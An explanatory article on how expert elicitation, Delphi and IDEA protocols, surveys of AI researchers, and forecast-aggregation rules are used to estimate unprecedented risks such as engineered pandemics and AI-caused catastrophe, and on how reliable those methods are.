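# Expert Judgement and Simulation as Tools for Foreseeing Unprecedented Technological Risks, and Their Track Record

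## What are these tools, and why are unprecedented risks hard for them?

Expert judgement and simulation are ways of estimating how likely an event is when there are too few recorded cases to count. An engineer can find out how often a type of pump fails by counting failed pumps, but this method doesn't work for an engineered pandemic or loss of control over an advanced AI system, because neither is known to have happened. *Unprecedented risks* are possible harms of a kind or size that has never occurred. A *foresight exercise* is any organised attempt to imagine, estimate or monitor possible futures. Governments, companies and research institutes run these exercises by questioning experts, building computer models, playing out crises and writing scenarios.

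### A question that counting cannot settle

Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 people with strong forecasting records how likely it was that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028. The median expert answered 0.3%, according to *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, a summary by the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the survey. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, put nearly the same question to 77 people and specified that "human-caused" covers accidents as well as deliberate releases. The median was again 0.3%, but the middle half of the answers ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold spread.

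The natural check is to count past cases. *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* (Dhawan, Pan-ngum and colleagues, 2026) lists 70 reported laboratory leaks between 1901 and 2024, 29 of which caused deaths. Several of the best-documented leaks were small compared with the disasters in question. Anthrax that escaped from a Soviet military plant in Sverdlovsk in 1979 killed 66 people by the official count, and an outbreak of equine encephalitis in Venezuela and Colombia in 1995 killed about 300.

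The 1977 influenza may pass the threshold. A strain that had vanished in the 1950s reappeared in China and the Soviet Union and spread around the world. Pielke, in *The Original Pandemic Lab Leak Debate*, puts the deaths at about 700,000, though Dhawan and colleagues, who treat the outbreak as a laboratory accident, note that estimates vary widely. One biosecurity expert thinks a genetic study, covered by Zimmer (2026) in the New York Times, points instead to a failed vaccine trial. In that case the outbreak would still be human-caused, but not a leak in the usual sense.

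COVID-19 is harder still to classify. An advisory group to the World Health Organization concluded in June 2025 that much of the necessary information was missing, and WHO (2025) ruled out neither animal spillover nor a laboratory leak. *Animal spillover?* (Carlson, 2026) reported that the argument intensified again in July 2026, after the release of Anthony Fauci's pandemic diaries. *Superforecasting COVID Origins* (2024), from the forecasting company Good Judgment, used experienced forecasters' judgement to assign probabilities to the competing explanations, even though the event was already in the past.

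The count is therefore zero, one or two. Over the 124 years from 1901 to 2024, one case gives a rate of 0.8% a year and two cases give 1.6%. Zero cases give a rate of zero, which is not credible. Starting the count in 1945 raises the non-zero rates by more than half. All the non-zero rates are above the experts' 0.3%, but that does not show the experts are wrong, because laboratories, vaccines and medicine have all changed since 1977. Neither candidate is much help in estimating the risk of a deliberate attack with an engineered pathogen, which the question also covers.

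### Judgements and simulations

The tools people use instead of counting past events fall into two families, the first of which gathers judgements. *Elicitation* turns a person's belief into a stated probability or range, and *aggregation* combines several people's estimates into one. In the Delphi method, which the American research institute RAND developed in the 1950s, panel members answer anonymous questionnaires over several rounds and may revise their answers after seeing a summary of the whole panel's answers.

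The other family consists of *simulations*, in which computers or people work out how a situation could unfold from stated assumptions. Madhav, Oppenheim and colleagues used computer simulations of epidemics to estimate that respiratory pandemics cause an average of 2.5 million deaths a year, with the deaths from rare, enormous events averaged over many quiet years. In RAND (2024), teams of researchers played hostile groups planning a biological attack, and a panel of experts scored the plans. In a *tabletop exercise*, participants sit around a table and discuss how they would respond to an unfolding crisis. The two families overlap a good deal, since experts scored the plans in RAND's game and people have to use judgement to choose the assumptions for any computer model.

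Both families of tools help people imagine what could happen, including events that nobody would infer from statistics, and monitor whether those events are becoming more likely. A *horizon scan*, a systematic search for early signs of new developments, does some of both. So does a *conditional forecast*, the probability of one event given that another has happened. The median expert in the 2025 survey raised their estimate of the yearly epidemic risk from 0.3% to 1.5% if an AI system matched a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. Anyone can then track the test scores, which change long before an epidemic starts.

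### How a forecast gets its score

A forecast can be judged right or wrong only if someone has defined what counts as an answer. *Resolution* means both the moment a question's answer becomes known and the rule that decides it. Writing that rule can take a lot of work. For example, the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will human bioengineering activities cause a biological event of high consequence* has a deadline of 1 January 2030. Because forensic evidence may never be conclusive, the organisers will decide by whether reputable sources find human bioengineering "highly likely" to be the cause. They also exclude any finding about COVID-19.

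Calibration and the Brier score are two common ways to assess forecasters once the outcomes are known. *Calibration* is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If a well-calibrated forecaster gives each of many events a 20% chance, about one in five of them will happen. The *Brier score* is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it does not), averaged over questions. Lower scores are better.

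Suppose a forecaster gives 90% to an event that happens and 20% to one that does not. The squared differences are (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 and (0.2 − 0)² = 0.04, so the Brier score, their average, is 0.025. A more cautious forecaster who said 60% and 40% would score 0.16, and one who always says 50% would score 0.25. The forecaster who always says 50% could be well calibrated, if half of the events happened, without giving anyone useful information.

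A good starting point for most forecasts is the *base rate*, which is how often events of the same kind have happened in the past. It is less obvious whether *domain experts* or *superforecasters* should adjust it for the case at hand. Domain experts are chosen for their knowledge of the subject. Those in the 2025 epidemic survey included heads of molecular biology laboratories and researchers at biosecurity think tanks, and 78% held a doctorate. Superforecasters are chosen for their measured accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments, mostly on short-range questions. The term comes from the Good Judgment Project, in which the psychologist Philip Tetlock and colleagues had more than 2,000 people forecast world events and found that some did consistently well whatever the subject.

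### What makes unprecedented risks different

A base rate needs a *reference class*, a set of past events similar enough to the one in question that their frequency helps estimate its probability. Unprecedented risks have no reference class that everyone accepts. One analyst of human-caused epidemics may count laboratory accidents, another terrorist attacks, and a third all pandemics. In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Righetti (2025) had to borrow reference classes from other fields for unprecedented events.

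Estimates of a risk can differ widely even when they use the same simple model. *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood* (Beard, Rowe and Fox, 2020) describes two estimates of the chance that laboratory research on modified influenza viruses would start a pandemic. Both multiplied the probability that a laboratory worker becomes infected by the probability that biosecurity then fails, but their results differed by a factor of more than ten million.

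The historical record can also make a risk look smaller than it is. If asteroids of a given size have a 0.004 probability of striking each year, there is a 67% chance that a century of records will contain no strike, and an analyst who counted only strikes would then put the risk at zero. Counting near misses helps, because the rate of close passes is evidence of the rate of strikes. A catastrophe that ended humanity would never appear in the record, because nobody would be left to write it down, so humanity's survival so far is weaker evidence of safety than it looks.

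Experts on unprecedented risks such as human extinction also get no feedback that could improve their next estimate, whereas a weather forecaster finds out every day whether it rained. One remedy is to test experts on *calibration questions*, whose answers the organisers know or will soon know, and to give more weight to the experts who do well. Beard and colleagues doubt that success on these questions carries over to unprecedented risks. Success at predicting next year's AI milestones might indicate good judgement about the distant future of AI, but they see no obvious way to check. Superforecasters' short-term success may not carry over either, since their accuracy fell significantly on questions more than 12 months ahead.

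We may learn little even from a question with a deadline, because a single forecast of 50% gets the same score whether or not the event happens. In a 2005 survey for the American senator Richard Lugar, which Righetti cites, experts put the chance of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack within five years at 50%.

The probabilities are also so small that it is hard to tell which forecast is more accurate. Suppose two forecasters put the yearly risk of the human-caused epidemic at 0.3% and 1%. After a year without one, their Brier scores are 0.000009 and 0.0001, both nearly perfect. Waiting longer does not help much. The probability of a century without such an epidemic is 74% if the true yearly risk is 0.3% and 37% if it is 1%, so even that result would favour the lower figure by only two to one.

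The difference still matters, because even at the minimum of 100,000 deaths, an annual risk of 0.005% means 5 expected deaths a year and a risk of 1% means 1,000. But people find it hard to tell small probabilities from one another, or from zero. Beard and colleagues report that when the researcher David Manheim asked infectious disease specialists about a natural disease that kills a billion people, the specialists disputed that it could ever happen. Manheim pressed them for a fundamental reason why not and had them think through what properties such a disease would need. By the end, only one still thought it was impossible.

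### Sixty-seven published estimates

People have published probability estimates despite these obstacles. Beard and colleagues collected 67 claims about the probability of 13 kinds of existential hazard, a term they use broadly for threats of human extinction, the collapse of civilisation or a major catastrophe commonly associated with these. They sorted the approaches into ten methods and rated each on four criteria: *rigour* (how well it uses the limited evidence), *uncertainty* (how well it handles and reports what is unknown), *accessibility* (whether a small research group could apply it) and *utility* (whether its results help with policy and communication).

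| Method | How it works | Rigour | Uncertainty | Accessibility | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analytical arguments | Reason from general premises, without evidence about a specific hazard | Very low | Very low | High | Very low |
| Extrapolation and toy models | Project past frequencies, or multiply a few probabilities | Low | Low | High | Low |
| Fault trees | Trace a failure back through "and" and "or" branches | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
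| Bayesian networks | Link causes by conditional probabilities and update them | High/medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Adapted large-scale models | Push an existing climate, epidemic or asteroid model to extremes | High | High | Very low | High |
| Individual opinion | One person states a figure | Low/medium | Very low | High | Low |
| Opinion surveys | Average many people's figures | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |
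| Weighted aggregation | Give some people's figures more weight | Low/medium | Low | Low | Low |
| Enhanced solicitation | Train, question or bring together experts in a structured way, as in Delphi | High/medium | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Prediction markets | Let people trade on the outcome | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |

The ratings are themselves informal expert judgements. They compare how the methods treat evidence, and no method came out best. They do not measure how often each method has been right, which nobody could do for existential hazards. Beard and colleagues thought that structured ways of questioning experts should be used much more, particularly for AI. Every source they found on the threat from AI relied at least partly on subjective opinion, as did 45% of the sources overall.

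The survey was more critical of how researchers handle the numbers. Researchers keep citing poor estimates when better ones exist. One widely cited figure for supervolcanic eruptions is higher than most others, and volcanologists often regard it as pessimistic. Several publications cite a 2006 working paper for an estimate of extinction risk, although its author never published it and no copy is available online. Many researchers did not say how uncertain they were, even when their method made that easy. The survey attributes this mainly to concern for reputation, because admitting doubt makes an author look less credible and explaining the reasoning makes it easier for others to find mistakes.

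Seth Baum took up the survey in the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's *Quantifying the Probability of Existential Catastrophe*. His first point concerns severity. The claims in the survey set different bars, some at extinction and others at collapse or lesser catastrophes, so their percentages are not directly comparable. Baum splits the probability in two:

P(existential catastrophe) = P₁ × P₂, where P₂ = P(S ≥ S_T)

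P₁ is the probability that the initial event occurs, such as a nuclear war. P₂ is the probability that its severity S reaches a threshold S_T, which Baum sets at the collapse of civilisation. For example, two analysts might agree on a 1% yearly chance of nuclear war. If one thinks civilisation would collapse in 10% of such wars and the other in 50%, their estimates of the yearly chance of collapse are 0.1% and 0.5%. They disagree only about how survivors would cope, which an expert in missile systems may know very little about. The threshold is also uncertain, because no one knows exactly how much damage would cause collapse.

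Baum also found that the easier a method is to use, the worse its results tend to be. The table mostly fits this pattern, though weighted aggregation is both hard to use and poorly rated. Better estimates therefore take more effort, and Baum added that they are not always worth it, because many decisions about a risk do not depend on its exact probability. In *Existential Risk Assessment* (2020), Beard, Rowe and Fox accepted the trade-off between rigour and accessibility but replied that researchers in the field could easily do better on both. Their original survey had already identified one easy improvement, since a single hour of training in probabilistic reasoning made people's forecasts noticeably more accurate.

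## How is a judgement elicited, and what distorts it?

When experts meet to agree on a number, senior people have more influence than their knowledge justifies, fluent talkers sway the others, and few people like to change their minds in front of colleagues. The Delphi method and the newer IDEA protocol are designed to let experts exchange evidence without this social pressure. The resulting estimate still depends on how the organisers word the question, who agrees to answer it and what other figures the experts have just seen.

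### The Delphi method

One early RAND project combined the opinions of horse-racing handicappers, who were convenient subjects because researchers could check their daily published forecasts within 24 hours. Olaf Helmer, Norman Dalkey, Nicholas Rescher and others at RAND then developed Delphi for questions where forecasts could not be checked against results in this way.

Dalkey's *Experiments in Group Prediction* (1968) listed three features: anonymity, rounds of summarised feedback, and a group answer given as a statistic, such as the median. Nobody in the group has to agree with that answer.

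*Systematic Use of Expert Opinions* (Helmer-Hirschberg, 1967) describes a version with four questionnaires. On the first, each member gives an estimate. The organisers work out the median and the interquartile range, which contains the middle half of the answers. Members see these figures on the second questionnaire and can revise their estimates, and anyone still outside the range explains why. The third presents those reasons with the new median and range, and anyone still outside the range explains why the opposing arguments did not persuade them. Members revise their estimates a last time on the fourth, and the median of those answers becomes the panel's estimate.

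Suppose seven members put the chance of some accident at 1%, 2%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 30% and 80%. The median is 10% and the interquartile range runs from 2% to 30%, so the members who answered 1% and 80% have to justify their estimates or change them. The other five can keep theirs without giving reasons.

Helmer's version stops after a fixed number of rounds. Other organisers stop when the answers barely change from one round to the next. A panel can reach that point without agreeing, for instance by settling into two camps, and the split is then a result worth reporting.

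### Agreement and accuracy

In *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts*, Dalkey and Helmer (1963) described an experiment RAND had run about a decade earlier. Seven experts took the viewpoint of a Soviet planner and estimated how many atomic bombs it would take to cut American munitions output by a given amount. Their first answers ran from 50 to 5,000. After five questionnaires, and some corrections by the experimenters, the answers ran from 167 to 360. Nobody could check the true figure, so the experiment could not show whether the estimates had become more accurate as they converged.

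To measure accuracy, RAND needed questions with known answers. In *The Delphi Method* (1969), Dalkey asked groups of students almanac-style questions whose answers they were unlikely to know but could estimate. Some groups discussed the questions face to face and others received anonymous feedback. More often than not, discussion made the group's estimate less accurate and anonymous feedback made it more accurate.

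Harold Sackman, also at RAND, was not satisfied with this. In *Delphi Assessment* (1974), he concluded that conventional Delphi was "unreliable and scientifically unvalidated" and useful at most as an informal way to generate ideas. Organisers had no consistent standard for choosing "experts", and laypeople's answers were often indistinguishable from the experts'. Sackman also thought the procedure manipulated people into agreement. The seven-member example shows how this could happen. Outliers have to do extra work to keep their answers, so a member who is unsure or busy can avoid that work by moving towards the median, which narrows the range even if nobody has learned anything.

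Gene Rowe and George Wright (1999) reviewed experiments on Delphi in *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool*. Delphi groups were more accurate than the simple average of estimates from people who had not interacted in 12 studies, less accurate in two and equally accurate in two. They outperformed ordinary meetings in five comparisons, did worse in one and tied in two. Rowe and Wright found no consistent evidence that Delphi outperformed other structured procedures. Many of the studies used students and general-knowledge questions, so they are weak evidence about specialists facing an unprecedented risk.

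Rowe and Wright's own experiments support part of Sackman's complaint. People who saw other members' reasons changed their forecasts less than people who saw only statistics, but their changes were more likely to be improvements. Convergence and accuracy therefore have partly different causes, and a panel can reach a narrow final range without knowing the answer precisely. The spread in the first round, before anyone has seen the median, is often a better guide to how much the experts disagree.

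### The IDEA protocol

IDEA stands for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate". Mark Burgman and colleagues in Australia developed it from Delphi, and it differs mainly in that the experts talk to each other. Each expert first investigates the question and answers it privately. A facilitator then shows the group all the answers without names, and the members discuss them, in person or remotely. The discussion is meant to bring out new evidence and different readings of the question, and the facilitator does not push for consensus. Each expert then makes a second private estimate, and the facilitator combines these mathematically, usually with equal weights. Some organisers instead use performance weighting, based on the experts' results on calibration questions.

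For a quantity, such as the number of cyberattacks next year, each expert answers four questions in order:

1. Realistically, what is the lowest plausible value?
2. Realistically, what is the highest plausible value?
3. What is your best estimate?
4. How confident are you, from 50% to 100%, that the true value lies between your lowest and highest values?

The facilitator asks for the low and high values first so that the expert thinks about reasons for extreme outcomes before settling on a best estimate. When the question asks for a probability, the facilitator usually drops the fourth step, because a confidence level for a probability confuses people.

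One expert may be 60% confident in a range and another 95%, so the facilitator has to put the ranges on the same footing before combining them. If L, B and U are the lowest, best and highest values, C is the stated confidence and T is the confidence the facilitator wants, the adjusted limits are:

L′ = B − (B − L) × T/C

U′ = B + (U − B) × T/C

If an expert gives a range of 10 to 40 attacks, a best estimate of 20 and a confidence of 60%, the formula converts this to a 90% range of 5 to 50. It assumes, only for convenience, that a range widens in proportion to the confidence required.

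Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018), in *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, tested the procedure on 14 future events on the Great Barrier Reef. They randomly assigned 76 participants to eight groups and scored their estimates once the outcomes were known. The pooled estimates almost always beat individual ones, and both improved in the second round. Discussion helped partly by clearing up ambiguous wording, which can persist through several rounds of anonymous questionnaires.

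Researchers now use the protocol for AI risks. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) break AI-assisted cybercrime into the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes in a year, the chance that each step of an attack succeeds, and the damage from a successful attack. Experts give a best guess and a range for each part, and a computer combines these estimates. There is little historical data to correct a bad estimate, so any bias in the elicitation carries through to the final damage figure.

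### Ranges that are too narrow

If someone gives many ranges and claims 80% confidence in each, about 80% of them should contain the true value. Usually fewer do, which is the standard sign of overconfidence. Speirs-Bridge, Fidler and colleagues (2010), in *Reducing Overconfidence in the Interval Judgments of Experts*, tested the four-step question on epidemiologists, public health experts and ecologists. When adjusted to 80% confidence, the experts' ranges contained the true value 68% of the time, which was still overconfident but much less so than in earlier studies.

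Two of their three studies compared the four-step question with a three-step version in which the researchers fixed the confidence level in advance. The four-step question did better. Both versions asked for the limits before the best guess, so the gain came from letting experts say how confident they were in their own ranges. The comparison therefore provides no evidence for the popular advice to ask for the range first.

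Overconfidence can be much smaller under other conditions. In a three-year geopolitical tournament in which thousands of people forecast hundreds of events, stated confidence exceeded accuracy by only about 3%. The forecasters gave probabilities for events that would soon resolve, and many had received training. *Developing Expert Political Judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) reports that less than an hour of training improved Brier scores by 6% to 11% over the four years of the same tournament series.

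### How wording moves a date by decades

The best evidence on how wording affects answers comes from AI Impacts, a research group that surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022 and 2023. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) reported the 2023 survey of 2,778 people who had published at six leading AI venues. They randomly assigned respondents different versions of many questions, so a large difference in answers between two versions is unlikely to be due to one group happening to contain more optimists.

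Each respondent estimated when a milestone would be reached by giving three pairs of years and probabilities, for example a 10% chance by 2030, 50% by 2045 and 90% by 2080. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's three points and averaged the curves. The headline date, often called the median forecast, is the year in which the averaged curve reaches 50%, not the middle respondent's answer.

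Some respondents forecast "high-level machine intelligence", the point when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Others forecast "full automation of labor", the point when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply. Both definitions concerned feasibility, not adoption. An occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so the two forecast dates should be close, but they were decades apart in all three surveys.

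| Survey | 50% chance of machines doing every task | 50% chance of machines doing every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

Grace and colleagues do not know why the question about occupations produced later dates than the question about tasks. Only the question about tasks asked respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Respondents who got the question about occupations had first considered truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and had named an occupation they expected to be among the last to go. Thinking of a specific hard case may have led them to give later dates. Some may also have ignored the instruction to consider only when automation would be feasible, and imagined how long employers would take to replace people.

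Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) make that last misreading in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND review. They describe full automation of labour in this survey as requiring "economic deployment", which the question had explicitly ruled out. Language models drafted most of the review's text and researchers checked it. If careful readers with the definition to hand can make this mistake, respondents hurrying through a long questionnaire probably made it too.

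The other large effect came from whether respondents had to supply years or probabilities when forecasting when machines would be able to do every task. In the *fixed-probabilities* version, they received the probabilities 10%, 50% and 90% and estimated the number of years until each was reached. In the *fixed-years* version, they received three time spans and estimated the probability for each. A person with a settled belief would give equivalent answers to both. In 2023 the fixed-probabilities group's answers gave a 50% chance within 17 years, while the fixed-years group's answers gave a 50% chance within 34. Grace and colleagues weighted the versions equally because they did not know which was more accurate.

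The 17-year difference is larger than the 13-year shift in the combined forecast between 2022 and 2023, when ChatGPT and GPT-4 were released. Switching from one version to the other between surveys could easily have hidden that shift or doubled it. Comparisons between years are reliable only because AI Impacts used both versions each time.

*The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts* compared the two formats among 1,147 people over five surveys. In simulations, the fixed-probabilities format recovered forecasters' underlying skill. This evidence concerns how well a format separates good forecasters from poor ones, and it does not settle whether AI researchers should have answered 17 years or 34.

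The survey's answers about extinction were also inconsistent. One group gave the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, and the median answer was 5%. Another gave the probability that this would happen because humans could not control advanced AI, and the median was 10%. The 2022 survey produced the same two medians. Loss of control is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction, so its probability cannot be higher than the total. Naming a particular cause seems to make the outcome easier to imagine and therefore more believable.

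Alexander, in *Through a Glass Darkly*, suggests that many respondents had no settled belief to report. Someone who has spent a career on computer vision may never have thought about when machines will do every job, and may choose a number of years that sounds far off. In 2022, respondents predicted that AI would be good enough to win the World Series of Poker in 2027, although by Alexander's account an AI had reached that standard in 2019. Across 32 milestones, the typical predicted date moved three years later in the six years between the first two surveys. It would have moved six years later if respondents had always chosen a date the same number of years away.

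In the 2023 survey, 196 participants made the more basic mistake of giving probabilities that fell over time, as if a milestone could be less likely to be reached by 2073 than by 2043. Grace and colleagues removed those answers.

### Who gets asked, and who replies

Early polls on the future of AI mostly surveyed people who were easy to reach. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025) describes several of them, including one from the early 1970s of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near the field. In 2011, 35 people at a single conference completed a paper questionnaire, a response rate of 41%. Their median date for a 50% chance of human-level machine intelligence was 2050. People who travel to a conference on machine intelligence may find the idea more plausible than colleagues who don't.

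AI Impacts avoided this by inviting everyone with a recent paper at the chosen venues and a working email address. About 18,500 people were reached and 15% responded, which is normal for a large survey of specialists. The invitations described the subject vaguely to avoid attracting people with strong views, and offered $50 after a pilot showed that payment raised the response rate. Grace and colleagues looked for signs that respondents were unusual and found none large enough to change the results much, but they could not learn the opinions of the 85% who did not respond.

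The mix of respondents can matter even when the response rate is good. Researchers whose first degree was from Asia expected machines to do every task 11 years earlier than other researchers did. People who had thought a lot about the social effects of advanced AI gave a median probability of extinction of 9%, compared with 5% for those who had thought little about them. Thinking about the subject may have improved their estimates, or worried people may think about it more. But widening the survey from two venues to six made little difference.

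### Very small probabilities

Probabilities far below 1% are the hardest to elicit. People often treat them as zero, but according to Avital Morris and the Forecasting Research Institute, they overstate them when asked to think about the event, so asking the question raises the probability they believe.

Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, gave an example in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). A New York Times journalist asked Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, how likely AI was to cause human extinction. Khan said she was an optimist and, as Karger recalls it, answered "maybe like 15%".

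The institute had seen something similar in its own survey of the American public. College graduates gave a median estimate of 5% for human extinction by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI. Both figures lay between the medians of superforecasters and domain experts, and Karger wondered at first whether the institute had needed to recruit either group. The institute then surveyed the same pool of people again, this time giving them about ten examples of known probabilities, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asking for answers in the form "1 in X". The medians fell to 1 in 15 million for extinction and 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI.

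The AI estimate had dropped by a factor of 600,000, from a 2% chance of extinction to 1 in 30 million, although no argument about AI had changed between the two surveys. In a world of eight billion people, that is a drop from 160 million expected deaths to about 270.

Part of the drop is probably *anchoring*, the pull of a number that a person has just seen. In one experiment, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a rigged wheel in front of people and then asked them what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. The median answer was 25% when the wheel stopped at 10 and 45% when it stopped at 65. When the institute removed the smallest of its example probabilities and asked again, several people chose the lowest number that remained. They may have been poor judges of probability, or they may have been using the bottom of the scale to mean "very unlikely".

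Percentages can anchor people too, because most of the ones they see in daily life are between 1 and 99. The institute changed the format and added the examples together, so its survey does not show how much each change mattered. It also did not test whether experts and superforecasters would shift as far. Their answers would probably move less, because they are more used to probabilities and many had already formed a view, but a much smaller effect could still change an estimate tenfold.

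According to *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023), the "1 in X" format can mislead people comparing 1 in 500 with 1 in 700, who may think the second risk is larger because 700 is the larger number. Below 1%, where percentages need decimals, frequencies work better than percentages, but only if they share a denominator. For example, the risk of death from lightning, about 3 in a million, is easy to compare with a risk of 20 in a million from another cause.

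Even when a probability is expressed as a frequency, people have to picture the cases. *How to Elicit Many Probabilities* (2013) describes a Dutch project on cancer of the oesophagus in which doctors struggled to imagine a hundred patients with a given set of characteristics, because the disease is rare in the Netherlands. When asked to mark probabilities on a line instead, the doctors tended to space the marks to look neat. The researchers also had them choose between lotteries, but the doctors found many of the situations hard to imagine, and the method was far too slow for the several thousand probabilities the project needed.

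Comparison with known risks looks more promising. In the interview, Karger asked Luisa Rodriguez how likely an American is to die of a bee or wasp sting, and Rodriguez guessed less than one in a million. After hearing the figure for lightning, Rodriguez reasoned that stings probably killed more people and changed the answer to 1 in 70,000. The true figure is about 1 in 50,000. Karger pointed out that one good guess proves little, and the kind of example that helped here also lowered the public's extinction estimates to 1 in 15 million.

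A larger experiment led by Pavel Atanasov was testing ways of asking about events whose frequency researchers know. With a few hundred participants, some of these had produced more accurate answers than others, but Karger did not yet know whether the result would hold. Morris and the institute also planned to check whether top forecasters contradict themselves on tiny probabilities, and to test them in simulated worlds where the organisers know the true odds.

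The results would matter for policy because some advocates of precaution argue that if forecasters cannot tell a 0.001% risk of catastrophe from a 0.000001% risk, regulators should treat the smaller estimate as though it were the larger. A technology could then face restrictions suited to a risk a thousand times greater than its assessors had reported.

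## How are many judgements combined into one?

Suppose five experts put the yearly probability of some catastrophe at 0.01%, 0.1%, 1%, 5% and 20%. A government that wants a single figure could report anything from about 0.05% to 5.2%, depending on the rule it uses to combine the answers. The choice of rule alone can change the estimate by a factor of about a hundred.

### Four rules applied to one panel

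The most popular rule is the arithmetic mean, which statisticians also call the *linear pool*. If n experts give probabilities p₁ to pₙ, the combined probability is:

p = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

The weights w add up to 1, and each is 1/n if the experts count equally. With equal weights, the five answers have a mean of 5.2%. More than three quarters of that comes from the expert who said 20%, and without that expert the mean would be 1.5%. If the expert who said 0.01% had said one in a billion instead, the mean would still be 5.2%.

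The median is the middle answer, 1%. It would stay at 1% even if the most worried expert said 90%, so it is popular for surveys that attract a few extreme answers. In a small panel it can still depend heavily on one person. If the middle expert dropped out, the median would be halfway between 0.1% and 5%, or about 2.6%.

The third rule works with odds, the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. A probability of 20% corresponds to odds of 0.2/0.8 = 0.25, or 1 to 4. The *geometric mean of odds* multiplies the experts' odds together, takes the nth root and converts the result back into a probability:

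O = (o₁ × o₂ × … × oₙ)^(1/n), and p = O/(1 + O)

For the five experts, O is 0.0067, or about 1 to 150, and the probability is 0.66%. This method is equivalent to averaging the logarithms of the odds, so for small probabilities an answer ten times too low has as much influence as one ten times too high. If the least worried expert said 0.0001% instead of 0.01%, the result would drop from 0.66% to 0.27%. If that expert said zero, the result would be zero whatever the other four said.

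*Extremising* pushes a combined forecast further towards 0% or 100% by raising its odds to a power d greater than 1. With d = 1.5, odds of 0.0067 become 0.00055 and the probability falls to about 0.05%, which is lower than four of the five experts' answers.

| Rule | Combined probability | Roughly |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 5.2% | 1 in 19 |
| Median | 1% | 1 in 100 |
| Geometric mean of odds | 0.66% | 1 in 150 |
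| Geometric mean of odds, extremised with exponent 1.5 | 0.05% | 1 in 1,800 |

### What the experts know, and who else knows it

The right rule depends on why the experts disagree. If one of the five has the correct probability and nobody can tell which, the rule should be the mean, because a one-in-five chance that the risk is 20% adds 4 percentage points to the overall probability by itself. If all five are roughly estimating from the same evidence, and are as likely to be ten times too high as ten times too low, the geometric mean of odds is more sensible. Experts on unprecedented risks often hold incompatible theories, which is closer to the first case and is a reason to take the mean seriously even when one estimate accounts for most of it.

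None of the first three rules adds the experts' evidence together. Satopää and Ungar (2015), in *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts*, proved that a weighted average of differing forecasts is always worse than the best possible combination, because averaging doesn't pool the forecasters' information. An average must fall between the lowest and highest forecasts, but the pooled evidence might justify a forecast outside that range.

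Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues (2017), in *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts*, distinguish three kinds of information. *Prior* information, such as a base rate, is available to the experts and to the person combining their forecasts. Each expert also has *private* information, and all the experts may have *shared* information that the person combining the forecasts lacks. Every forecast includes the prior information, so averaging counts it repeatedly and leaves the result too close to the base rate, an error that extremising can correct.

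For example, suppose the public record shows 1 accident in 100 years of laboratory operation. Two experts each have a separate private record of another 100 laboratory-years, with 5 accidents. Each adds their own record to the public one and reports a yearly risk of 6 in 200, or 3%. Someone with all three records would report 11 in 300, or 3.7%. But if both experts had seen the same private record, 3% would already be correct. Shared information reduces the case for extremising, and Lichtendahl and colleagues show that it can even justify moving the forecast back towards the base rate.

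The direction of the push matters as much as its size. In the laboratory example the correct adjustment is upwards, away from the 1% base rate. The power formula pushes away from 50% instead, so it turns two forecasts of 3% into 0.5%, about a seventh of the right answer. A more general formula pushes away from the odds O₀ that everyone started with:

log(extremised odds) = log O₀ + d × (log O − log O₀)

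When the shared starting point is 50%, this is the same as the power formula, and for the panel of five with an exponent of 1.5 it gives 0.05%. With the same exponent, a starting point of 5% gives 0.24% and a starting point of 0.1% gives 1.7%, which is higher than the unextremised 0.66%.

### Why extremising works on ordinary questions

One reason to extremise is that random errors push the mean towards 50%. A person who means to say 1% can err upwards by many percentage points but downwards by only one. Baron, Mellers and colleagues (2014), in *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme*, note that this does not affect the median and arguably does not affect the mean of the log odds. Anyone who already uses the geometric mean of odds therefore has one less reason to extremise.

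There is still good evidence that extremising helps on everyday forecasting questions. In *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts*, Sevilla compared rules for combining forecasts on 899 resolved yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, a public forecasting website. When all forecasts counted equally regardless of age, the Brier score was 0.138 for the mean, 0.134 for the median, 0.130 for the geometric mean of odds and 0.126 for an extremised version with an exponent of 1.5. Another version, which pushed forecasts away from 36%, the share of questions that resolved "yes", scored 0.120. Always answering 36% would have scored 0.230.

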